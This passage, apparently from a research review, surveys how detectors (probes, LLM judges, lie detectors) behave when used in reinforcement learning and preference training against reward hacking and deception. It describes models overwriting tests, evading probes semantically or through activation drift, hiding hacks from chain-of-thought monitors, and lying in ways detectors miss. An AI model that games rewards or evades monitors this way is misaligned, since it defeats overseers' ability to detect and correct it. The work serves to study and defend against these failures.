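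The last row, comments admitting that something was wrong with the code, may matter more. Without a judge, 42% of hacks contained such a comment, and the judge did better on those hacks. Under the penalty, these comments nearly vanished. Losing them probably hurt the judge's accuracy more than the new explanations did, although this correlation is also small. Not all the features changed in the direction that helps a hack get past the judge. Prose before the code became more common, even though the judge was more accurate when it was present. The statistical tests behind these correlations are only approximate because rollouts from the same run resemble each other.

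### Detectors that never matched the hack

A low detection rate during training can result from a weak probe rather than from evasion. In the medical task, a probe penalty did not reduce hacking at all, but that probe had caught only 18% of sycophantic answers in tests before training, so the model could keep hacking without changing the form of the hack.

The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in advance, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged as hacking increased rapidly. (The paper's main text attributes the 68% to the training dataset, but its results table attributes it to held-out biographies from the same task.) The threshold that gave 68% also flagged 32% of good biographies. If that false-positive rate still held during training, the probe detected the new hacks no better than flagging biographies at random would.

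Wong and colleagues do not separate how much of this fall comes from the text and how much from drift. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the hacks in the advance test came from models that had finished learning to hack, while the 30% refers to hacks from when the behavior was just emerging. Biographies from that period may contain fewer or subtler invented details. A trainer who tests a probe only on fully developed hacks can overestimate how well it will work when hacking first emerges, which is when catching it would do the most good.

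### An earlier version in which the probe worked

In December 2025, almost a year before these results, the same three researchers published a first version of the coding experiment as *Steering RL Training*. Its conclusion about probes was much more optimistic. None of the runs with a probe penalty turned to hacking, and no run produced more than three hacks in total. Several things changed between the two versions:

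| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per setup | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Data behind the main coding probe | Hacks from this kind of task | Deception and sycophancy elsewhere |
| Type of probe | Logistic regression at layer 34 | Small network that weights tokens, at layer 22 |
| AUROC on coding hacks | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Three seeds are weak evidence. Even if 63% of runs would hack in the long term, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in three. Evasion also had less time to develop in the shorter runs, since models without a detector took 80 to 100 steps to discover the hack.

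The difference, though, is most likely due to the data. The first probe was trained on hacks by models that had already found this loophole and two related ones. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on real hacks again in 2026, it suppressed hacking in all ten seeds, though on an easier set of problems. The two papers are therefore compatible. A probe fitted to the exact hack can stop it, but a general deception probe, which is what a trainer would have before anyone has seen the hack, usually cannot.

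The earlier paper also contained hints of evasion. In runs that ended up hacking, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between start and finish, while in other runs it barely fell or even improved. In one run with a judge, the average response grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was right well under half the time on the longest responses. At the time, the researchers called the evidence suggestive because it came from so few runs.

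### Did the probe penalty cause the drift?

In the discussion under the 2025 post, a researcher who had worked on a separate study of deception probes proposed that reinforcement learning first leads the model to write hacks, then reinforces them thousands of times, and that in the process the model stops representing them as deceptive. On this account, the activations drift and a deception probe's score falls because the property the probe measures has changed. The word "evasion" suggests instead that training shifted the activations because the probe was reading them.

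The researcher tested this with a 20-question quiz on whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable, and with the layer-22 probe's scores on a fixed set of hacks. The comparison included models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given texts and uses neither rewards nor a probe.

| Model | Change in probe score on fixed hacks | Quiz answers endorsing the override, out of 20 |
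|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning without a probe | −0.17 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning on hacks from the run with the penalty | −0.27 | 12 |
| Fine-tuning on hacks written by the starting model when prompted | −0.13 | 10 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for this account. A model that only imitated the hacks, with no probe in its own training, drifted as much as the model trained against the probe. However, the hacks it imitated came from a run with a penalty, which had favored texts that score low. Without that influence, about half of the drift remains (last row).

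The explanation also fits the order of events in Wong and colleagues' runs, where drift appeared only once hacking was common. It can account for the extra drift under a penalty if the penalty favors hacks that look more innocent and if imitating such hacks changes the model more. In a pair of examples that the researcher picked for clarity, the hack from the penalized run printed plausible test output, while the one from the unpenalized run had a comment calling the code a placeholder. Such admissions nearly disappeared under the judge penalty, which is consistent with the penalty favoring innocent-looking hacks.

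But imitation does not easily explain the drift in the run without hacking, where the model had no successful hacks to imitate and the probe's detection rate on stored hacks still fell from 89% to 48%. Wong and colleagues also saw a drift of −0.32 in runs where a probe trained on real hacks had kept hacking from taking over. In these cases, something about the penalty itself must have moved the activations, perhaps because it penalized many honest programs by mistake. Both processes probably occur, with imitation accounting for much of the drift in runs where hacking takes over.

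Duan's experiments showed that ordinary training also moves activations, sometimes substantially. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the performance of probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Drift during a penalized run is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it, unless there is a comparison run without the penalty.

Further experiments could separate the two explanations. One would move the penalty to a probe at another layer. If the penalty causes the drift, the largest shift should move to the new layer too. The researcher who proposed the imitation account expects it to stay near layer 22, where deception was originally easiest to read, and reports a large shift at layer 27 even in models trained without a probe. Another experiment would penalize a probe but remove every rollout that touches the tests, so that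 the model never learns from a hack. Imitation could not cause drift under those conditions.

A third test would compare two probes on the same hacks from late in training, one for deception and one for whether a program redefines its tests. If the model has only stopped treating the hack as deceptive, the second probe should keep working. This test is the most useful of the three for trainers because it would show whether a narrow, factual probe is a safer choice than one for a broad concept like deception. Under either explanation, the original probe no longer flags the hacks, and the researcher behind the imitation account agrees that trainers need to keep checking for this failure.

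### Reasoning that no longer mentions the hack

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A detector can also check this text, which can reveal a plan to hack before the hack appears. Wong and colleagues turned off the chain of thought, but other researchers have found that it can stop being useful evidence while the model continues to hack.

Baker and colleagues (March 2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalizing a model's reasoning about hacks can remove signs of the hacks from the reasoning without stopping the hacks. In later experiments that reproduced this with Qwen3-4B, the model also kept hacking on tasks outside the training set, while the monitor flagged almost nothing. The published curves for that result come from the clearest of four runs.

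Drori and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, showed that training that penalizes only the final answer can still alter the reasoning. One cause is that the same weights produce both, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning. The other is that the answer depends on the reasoning before it. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to answers that pass the detector, training reinforces that reasoning along with the answer.

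In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems under pressure from a monitor that read its reasoning. They then selected a checkpoint that often failed hidden tests without any sign of this in its reasoning. This checkpoint hacked 86.3% of the time. The monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks and flagged 2.9% of the other responses, so it was slightly more likely to flag a response without a hack. Because the researchers chose the checkpoint for its concealment, these figures describe an extreme case rather than a typical one.

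They then tried to reverse the damage with a reward that doesn't involve a monitor. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output o, the reward is

(1/|o|) × [log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, z′))],

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens and the average runs over all the reasoning texts z′ sampled for that prompt. The reward is high when a response's own reasoning makes its output much more predictable than the other texts do. Vague reasoning that would fit any output earns nothing. A second term keeps the model's outputs for a given piece of reasoning close to what they were before, which discourages the model from turning its reasoning into a private code.

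After this training, the model hacked 26.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the hacks while flagging 3.9% of the other responses. These figures imply that the monitor would have flagged about 1.6% of all responses before the repair and about 12.8% afterward. The alarm rate rose eightfold while hacking fell by more than two thirds, so a trainer who compared the two models by alarm rate would have preferred the earlier one, which hacked in most of its responses.

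## Choosing where the detector's score enters training

In most of the runs described so far, the detector's score lowered the model's reward. The trainer can also add the score to the loss, the quantity that gradient descent minimizes, and differentiate through the detector. A third option is to use the score only to screen out flagged rollouts. A probe can be used in all three ways, but a judge can be used only for penalties and screening, because it reads discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass back through them to the model.

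### What each gradient changes

Let y be a rollout for the prompt x, h the activation that the probe reads, z = w·h + b the probe's score, and c the weight that the trainer gives the score. Adding c·z to the loss contributes this gradient with respect to the model's weights θ:

c · ∇z = c · (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ w.

The factor ∂h/∂θ describes how each weight affects the activation h, so the update pushes h directly against the probe's direction w while the text stays fixed.

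A reward penalty produces a different update. For a task reward r, the model's weights move along

E[(r − c·z) · ∇ log π(y | x)], where log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The score z is now only a number that determines how strongly to raise or lower the probability of each sampled token. (GRPO uses the normalized advantage in place of r − c·z.)

Suppose, for example, that the activation is h = (3, 4) and the probe's weights are w = (1, 0), so the score is 3. The next layer applies the weights (2, 1) to the activation and outputs 10. If we rotate the activation by about 37 degrees, to (0, 5), and rotate the next layer's weights by the same angle, to (1, 2), the next layer still outputs 10, so the model assigns every text the same probability as before. But the probe's weights have not changed, so its score drops to 0.

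A loss term pushes the network toward this rotation, because the score falls as the rotation begins. A penalty does not, because the rotation leaves log π unchanged for every text, so the policy gradient has no component in that direction, however large the penalty. In a real network, a change of basis has to be compatible with the normalization between layers, but the same argument applies. A network can also hide a property more thoroughly than by rotating it. *Toy model of activation obfuscation* describes an encoding that makes two common types of linear probe nearly useless, although a nonlinear probe could still read the property.

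### Can a penalty hide activations anyway?

The main objection is that reinforcement learning can reach any rewarded outcome it samples, even without a gradient through the detector. Even if only one rollout in 10,000 contains a hack that a probe misses, a run of 102,400 rollouts would produce about ten of them. If one of these is the only rewarded rollout in its group, the update strongly favors similar hacks.

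This objection is correct about text, but it doesn't rebut the rotation example, because training can select wording that happens to evade the detector but can't select a rotation that way. A penalty should therefore lead to semantic evasion, with any representation drift as a side effect.

The drift that Wong and colleagues measured only partly fits this. They concluded that an ordinary penalty is enough to teach representation evasion, but in a follow-up comparison, another researcher found about two thirds of the drift without a penalty. The coding run that drifted without hacking is harder to explain as a side effect.

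A likely explanation is that raising the probability of a text also changes the activations that produce it. If low-scoring programs share certain activations, strengthening whatever produces those activations can lower the scores of other programs too. The amount of drift also depends on how well the probe fits the run. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three runs and repeated those runs with a penalty from that probe, drift was zero. With the same probe and seven new random seeds, it was −0.32.

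The gradient argument is therefore right about the mechanism. It doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working under a penalty, but it is a reason to prefer a penalty to a loss term. In Fel and colleagues' arithmetic game, the original probe stayed mostly usable until training also used the gradient through the probe's score.

Not everyone expected this ordering. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) argued that researchers should study both routes and said it was unclear how much harder it is to break a probe without a gradient through it. One commenter guessed that the reward route would be worse because the evasion would carry over to more probes, while a loss term would probably defeat only the probe it targeted. The coding runs count against this guess because the drift was concentrated near the penalized layer, although training against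 one judge did reduce the accuracy of three others.

The options also differ in engineering effort. Nanda considered it very difficult to build model internals into the training systems of leading AI companies. Putting a probe's score in the reward is easier, since the trainer can run the probe during sampling or pass each finished rollout through the model again. Another commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days at most.

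### What happens to a group under screening

Wong and colleagues screened rollouts by leaving flagged ones out of the group's mean and standard deviation and giving them no policy gradient, so only the KL penalty still applied to them. The following example compares screening with a 3-point penalty on flagged rollouts. Of 16 attempts at a hard problem, 12 fail without hacking and earn 0.5 points each, and four are hacks that earn 3.5 points each. The detector catches three of the hacks.

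| Rollout | Advantage without a detector | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Hack that the detector flags | +1.73 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Hack that the detector misses | +1.73 | +3.87 | +3.46 |

The missed hack gets a large positive advantage under either a penalty or screening, so screening does little against semantic evasion. The two methods differ more clearly on false alarms. If all 16 attempts are honest failures and the detector flags one by mistake, a penalty pushes the model toward whatever lowers the detector's score on honest programs. Screening removes the flagged attempt, and because the other 15 rewards are equal, the group has no effect on the model.

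This may be why screening with probes showed no representation drift in the coding experiments. Hacking still emerged in some of those runs through semantic evasion. Screening with judges was no better than using penalties.

Screening can also fail when the detector makes no mistakes. Wong and colleagues screened rollouts with the true labels, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted a rollout as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and its solution failed the real ones. A correct solution that also overwrote the tests therefore passed the screen and earned the full reward, which reinforced the habit of overwriting tests. Once the habit was common, hacks kept appearing, and the screen could only discard them, whereas a penalty would have discouraged them.

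The trainer can screen more broadly, removing answers that score just below the original threshold. Wong and colleagues did this in the medical task by lowering the probe's threshold, which raised the share of sycophantic answers flagged from 18% to 75% and the share of acceptable answers flagged from 10% to 48%. Combined with screening and easier questions, the lower threshold reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The same approach was much less effective for biographies, where hacking fell by 9 points and screening was slightly worse than a penalty.

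Broad screening leaves fewer rollouts to learn from. At a 40% flag rate, a batch of 256 shrinks to about 154. In the December 2025 version of the coding experiment, screened models still solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized models at the same detector accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But hacking emerged in more of the screened runs, and in one of them the screen eventually dropped over half the rollouts, which gave the remaining hacks more influence on each update.

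### Monitor reward dominance

A trainer who uses a penalty also has to decide how strong to make it. Wong and colleagues measure strength as monitor reward dominance, the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps:

average of |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|).

As a rough example, suppose every early program compiles and 20% are correct, so the average reward is 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1. With a 3-point penalty, the coding probe's dominance is about 0.02 at the strictest threshold, which flags 0.8% of honest answers, 0.26 at the middle threshold, which flags 9.6%, and 1.08 at the loosest, which flags 39.7%. The model hardly ever hacks in its first 20 steps, so nearly all of these penalties are false alarms. Dominance therefore mostly measures how much the detector penalizes honest answers before hacking becomes common.

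The researchers varied dominance by setting the penalty at half, one or two times the correctness reward, moving the threshold, and changing how the score affected the reward. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every flagged rollout, while a progressive penalty reduces every rollout's reward in proportion to its score. The researchers treated screening as the weakest form of intervention.

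Higher dominance went with less hacking (r = −0.65) and more representation drift toward evasion (r = −0.24, since drift toward evasion is negative). Dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in drift, so there is much better evidence that a stronger penalty reduces hacking than that it increases drift. The drift result also applies only to probes, because the judges' dominance stayed between 0 and 0.15, too narrow a range to analyze.

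At the strongest setting, a progressive penalty at twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers. The average penalty in this setup was about as large as the reward for a correct program. One of the degenerate programs returned its input and solved nothing, but its probe score was only 0.03, and it kept 0.45 of the 0.5 points for code that compiles.

GRPO's normalization helps explain why a progressive penalty is so risky. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they normally earn equal rewards and the group has no effect. A progressive penalty gives each attempt a slightly different reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies those differences, so the model gets a full-sized update toward the failed attempt that scores lowest on the probe. On hard problems, this can happen in many groups.

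Penalties can also work well. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested three changes to reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to hack from its fine-tuning data. All three reduced hacking to below 20%, but only a flat penalty for detected hacks let performance on the real task keep improving. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on other coding problems, from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data also worked well, and it requires reliable labels only once.

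### When honest work pays better than hacking

Wong and colleagues use expected rewards to explain when a penalty succeeds. Take a detector that is right 90% of the time on hacks and on honest attempts alike. A hack earns 3.5 points, and the detector catches nine out of ten and subtracts 3 points, so the average is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

When hacking usually starts, the model solves about 35% of problems. An honest attempt then earns an average reward of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. The detector wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, which lowers that average by 0.3 to about 1.25, compared with 0.8 for hacking.

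The same calculation works for any detector. With a penalty of c points and a solve rate of s, trying pays better than hacking when

c × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > 3 × (1 − s).

At a 35% solve rate, the right-hand side is 1.95. A penalty of 1.5 points is too small even with a perfect detector, because a caught hack would still earn 2 points and an honest attempt only 1.55. This agrees with the coding results, in which light penalties didn't reduce hacking at all and the model could keep hacking without first evading the detector.

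With a 3-point penalty, honest work is the better choice on average only if the difference between the two rates exceeds 0.65. In tests before training, the difference was 0.64 for the main judge and 0.41 for the probe at its middle threshold. Both fell short, so evasion does not fully explain why they failed. A 6-point penalty would require a difference of only 0.33, but it would also double the points lost to each false alarm.

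GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a further difficulty doesn't show up in averages across problems. If the model cannot solve a problem, an honest attempt under the 90% detector earns 0.2 points on average, while a hack still earns 0.8. A 4-point penalty would reverse the order, with an honest attempt earning 0.1 and a hack earning −0.1.

Easier problems have a similar effect because they raise s. Without any detector, the model hacked in all ten runs on the standard problems, compared with six in ten on an easier set where its initial solve rate was 49%. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easier set. Doubling the length of the easier runs made little difference, so they had probably settled by the original stopping point.

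### Random and systematic errors

The 90% detector in this calculation was simulated. Wong and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels to produce detectors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The 90% and 70% versions did at least as well as the real probe and judge, even when the real detector was more accurate before training. By the formula above, the judge should have worked better than the 70% version, whose rates differ by only 0.40, compared with 0.64 for the judge.

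When errors are random, the detector is equally likely to miss any hack, so training can't favor a type of hack that it misses more often. But a real detector's errors depend on the text. Suppose 90% of early hacks take a form the detector catches 95% of the time, and the other 10% take a form it catches only 45% of the time. The overall rate is again 90%, and the average hack still earns 0.8 points. But the rarer form earns 3.5 − 0.45 × 3 = 2.15 points, compared with 1.25 for an honest attempt. As training favors that form, the true positive rate falls from 90% toward 45%.

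Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using programs that check answers to arithmetic problems. A checker that accepts a wrong answer is like a detector that misses a hack, because in both cases bad work earns full reward. They call errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the response. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result.

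When the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word, the model's accuracy depended on the word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" was enough to pass, and 0.6% when "python" was. Models that learned to write "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem properly, while those that learned to write "python" produced code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. The damage depended mostly on how often the model already used the pattern and whether responses containing it tended to be correct.

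The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, and training leveled off early. They then had it accept near misses on only one side. This lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

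Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm, because the model could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. The equivalent for a detector is a false alarm triggered by a harmless habit, which the model can drop. But the probe's scores on real hacks may fall along with its false alarms, as they did in the coding run that drifted without hacking.

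These experiments used artificial errors on an easy task, but real judges have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve outputs that began with it. They also qualify the reassuring result about random errors, noting that such errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or the run includes a KL penalty.

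When choosing a detector, accuracy on a fixed test set matters less than whether the detector's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can find. In Wong and colleagues' tests before training, the judge GLM 5.1 and the main Qwen judge were almost equally accurate, at 85.2% and 85.7%. After training, models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the Qwen judge. Letting the judges reason before their verdict improved the Qwen judge but made GLM 5.1 worse. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. This would reveal a fall in the true positive rate, which an earlier test cannot predict.

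### Choosing between the routes

| Route | What speaks for it | Cost in task performance | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss term | It acts directly on activations, works on stored text and needs no contrast between rollouts. | The coding experiments did not test this route, so its cost there is unknown. | The probe's scores fall on stored hacks, while the model may still hack. |
| Reward penalty | It works with probes and judges, and pushes against the hacks it catches. | False alarms punish honest work, and very strong penalties can stop the model from attempting the task. | Hacks take new forms, scores on stored hacks may drift, or answers become empty. |
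| Screening | With probes, it caused no measured drift, and false alarms don't push scores down. | It was slightly cheaper than a penalty in the 2025 experiment, but broad screens leave fewer rollouts to learn from. | Missed hacks and near misses spread, or the screen drops a growing share of each batch. |

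## Using the detector once to label a fixed dataset

Penalties, screening and loss terms all use the detector's score while the model is changing. A trainer can instead run the detector once, before training, on a stored set of responses and use its flags to decide which of two responses to a prompt counts as better. The model then learns from these preferences. Because the detector doesn't run during training, changes in the model's activations can't affect the labels, and no gradient passes through the detector as it would with a loss term.

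This protection is weaker if the trainer fits a reward model to the labels and uses it for reinforcement learning. The reward model learns to reproduce the detector's labels, including the wrong ones, and reinforcement learning then keeps changing the main model so that its new responses score higher on the reward model.

### A dataset of paired lies and truths

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested both versions on DolusChat, a dataset they built with 65,000 examples. Each example has background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's AI system about rumors of trouble with its recommendations. The background facts include a glitch that showed age-inappropriate content to children. The truthful answer admits this, and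 the deceptive one denies it and adds that usage is up 12%.

The procedure, which they call SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), goes like this:

1. Train a probe on 5% of the pairs, using correct labels.
2. Run it over the responses in another 90% of the pairs, which is 58,500 pairs.
3. Send each flagged response to an expensive reviewer who recognizes lies, and each unflagged one to a cheap reviewer who doesn't.
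4. Turn the reviewers' scores into preferences and train on them.

The reviewers were simulated. A truthful answer scores 1, a lie that the probe misses scores 2, and a flagged lie scores −1. The chance that the lie beats the truth is

e^(lie's score) / (e^(lie's score) + e^(truth's score)),

so an undetected lie wins 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12%. (The paper prints 5% for flagged lies, but its own scores give 12%.) The setup deliberately rewards lying, as long as the probe doesn't notice.

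### What stored pairs can teach

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from the pairs without a reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives the loss as

−log σ(β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)]),

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets how closely training ties the model to it. Lowering the loss makes y_c more likely relative to y_r. Both texts come from the stored set, so the model never gets feedback on anything it has just written.

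If the probe catches a share t of the lies (its true positive rate), the lie wins in 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t of the pairs. At a true positive rate of 70%, the lie wins in 30% of pairs, and it wins in more than half only when the rate is below about 38%. A model that can't tell which lies the probe misses should therefore learn to be honest even from a mediocre detector. DPO gives the model little chance to learn which lies those are, because it trains on only one lie and one truthful answer for each question.

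Cundy and Gleave compared this with GRPO. They trained a reward model on the same preferences, sampled eight responses per prompt, and used the model to score them. Suppose six of the eight are truthful, one is a lie of the kind the probe flags, and one is a lie of the kind it misses. If the reward model has learned the reviewers' scores perfectly, the rewards are six 1s, a −1 and a 2. The undetected lie gets an advantage of +1.44 and each truthful answer gets +0.16, so the update favors the lie nine times as strongly as any single truthful answer. The next batch will contain more lies like it, which GRPO can then compare with each other.

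### Deception rates under GRPO and DPO

The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lied in 22% of its answers. After GRPO, models lied more than 85% of the time if the probe's true positive rate had been 60% to 70%, and less than 25% of the time if it had been above 80%. With DPO, the deception rate rose gradually as the probe got worse. It never exceeded 65%, according to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of its own research. The table shows some individual settings.

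| Method | Probe's true positive rate | KL coefficient | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| GRPO | about 68% | near 0 | up to 95% |
| GRPO | about 68% | 0.5 | about 25% |
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 0.1 | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | all values tested | under 10% |

The KL penalty limits how far GRPO can move the model toward lies that the reward model scores highly. With a coefficient of 0.001, every answer followed the same template, opening with a note about responding with caution and then reporting what "initial reports suggest". At the default of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent. When the probe caught about 91% of lies, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

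One reason is that the reward model has fewer undetected lies to learn from. The 58,500 pairs contain about 18,700 undetected lies at a true positive rate of 68%, but only about 5,300 at 91%. Cundy and Gleave also trained a second reward model to predict the scores directly. It recognized about 70% of undetected lies when the probe's true positive rate was 60%, about 55% when it was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. But as the true positive rate rose from 70% to 88%, the trained model's deception rate fell from about 90% to 25%. Cundy and Gleave consider this drop too large for the reward model's recognition alone to explain. A tipping point like the one for penalties may contribute, since lying earns more reward than telling the truth only if the reward model scores some kind of lie above the 1 point for a truthful answer.

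The lies that evaded the probe relied on careful wording. In one test, the background facts state that a museum exhibit about a company's environmental record is fabricated, and the user asks whether anyone has independently verified it. The probe scored the stored lie, a plain yes, above 0.9999. A model trained with GRPO replied that the company's goals were part of its "verified corporate strategies" and needed no independent verification, and the probe scored that reply 0.0006. Cundy and Gleave computed both scores with the original model's activations, so the second reply is an example of semantic evasion.

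The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because GRPO and DPO differ in other ways too. DPO may simply learn less from the same preferences, including the parts a trainer wants the model to learn. On-policy methods usually perform better, and DolusChat doesn't measure answer quality, so it can't show whether DPO's honesty comes with worse answers. Some variants of DPO generate new pairs during training, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. That would bring back exploration, and the detector would have to label the new pairs.

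Some evidence suggests that preference training does little to weaken probes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that preference optimization on a probe's scores left toxicity easier for probes to detect than classifier-based methods did.

### Larger models lie less, partly because they start out more honest

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the on-policy version with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models up to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that models of every size moved about equally far from their reference models. When the probe caught 99% of lies during labeling, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

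The trend was clear for true positive rates of 80% and above, although the largest model had only one run per setting. Much of the improvement probably comes from larger models lying less before this training. The smallest models lied in around 80% of their answers and the largest in less than 20%. In a regression across runs, the reference model's rate of undetected lies predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for such lies did. That preference grew with model size when the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, so larger reward models were better at learning what the probe misses.

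The follow-up also suggests that the 2025 deception rates for GRPO were too low. Cundy and Gleave counted only answers that directly contradict the background facts, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues also counted misleading omissions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70% detector, the old judge prompt labeled 57.5% of answers deceptive and the new one 74%. A human who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either label agreed with the new prompt's label in 28 of them. In one disagreement, a curator asks whether a museum's collection is ready for a gala, and the model praises a new desk without mentioning that a prized vase is probably counterfeit.

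Drift does not explain the lies that the probe missed. Refitting the probe on the trained models' activations changed the rate of undetected lies by no more than the variation between runs, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

### What false alarms cost in review

The probe in these experiments learned from the same kind of conversation that it later labeled. A trainer without correct labels for the target task has to use other data, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on MASK, about 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, and on TrueFalseFacts, 612 simple statements. With thresholds that caught 90% of the lies in DolusChat, the false positive rates were:

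| Model family | Probe trained on DolusChat | Probe trained on MASK | Probe trained on TrueFalseFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3% | 3.7% | 14% |
| Qwen | 1.9% | 43% to 67% | not reported |

Suppose a trainer has 100,000 stored answers, of which 1% are lies, and each review takes five minutes. Each Qwen probe flags 900 of the 1,000 lies. The probe with a 1.9% false positive rate also flags 1,881 honest answers, so one person working full-time could review all 2,781 flagged answers in about six weeks. The probe with a 43% false positive rate flags 42,570 honest answers, and the same person would need almost two years to review all 43,470 flagged answers and would find no more lies.

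Training the probe takes reviews too. Cundy and Gleave put the total at

(lies needed for training) / f + n × (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)),

where f is the share of answers that are lies, n is the number of answers to label, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If 1% of answers are lies, finding 3,000 of them by random review takes 300,000 reviews, far more than the labeling itself. A probe trained on only 300 examples still caught 80% of lies at a 5% false positive rate, so a worse probe can be cheaper overall.

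Cundy and Gleave's cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, removes the expensive reviewers after the probe is trained and gives every flagged answer a score of −1, honest or not. In their early tests, deception rose again when the probe caught more than 90% of lies, mostly because of one model, and they suspected that false alarms were teaching the reward model about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise, even with a probe that flagged about half of honest answers, but they didn't test whether rejecting so many honest answers harmed the models' other abilities.

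A mismatch can also arise within the same task. Other companies' models wrote the DolusChat answers, and when the threshold was set for a high true positive rate, a probe trained on those answers flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's own honest answers. Training the probe on the model's own answers produced far fewer false alarms. Unfamiliar tasks remain a problem even with this kind of training. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on models' own lies and found that they barely beat prompted detectors on lies unlike the training data.

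### Labels from before the behavior appeared

The main drawback of labeling once is that the labels describe only behavior from before training. Answers collected before Wong and colleagues' coding runs, for example, would have contained few or no hacks to label. If a hack appears only later, DPO has no pairs that discourage it. A reward model does score the hack, but does so without relevant training examples until the trainer replaces it with one trained on newer outputs.

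Even data from the right model can miss the behavior that matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually had to instruct their models to deceive, but the models sometimes lied without instruction. The probe separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers point out that these lies were subtle, and that several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Some of the misses may therefore be harmless, but spontaneous lies are the ones a trainer most needs to label.

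An advantage of stored data is that a trainer can go back to it. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests after DPO training that it had refused before. The researchers used a probe to find the preference pairs responsible, removed them and trained again, which significantly reduced the behavior. This approach requires a second training run, and someone has to notice the new behavior first.

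## Reading the activations of a frozen copy of the model

Labels fixed before training are safe from drift, but they cover only the behavior that existed by then. To score new rollouts without letting drift affect the score, the trainer can have the probe read a frozen snapshot of the model. A training step then goes like this:

1. The current model writes a group of rollouts.
2. The snapshot, usually the starting model, processes each prompt and rollout in one forward pass, without generating anything.
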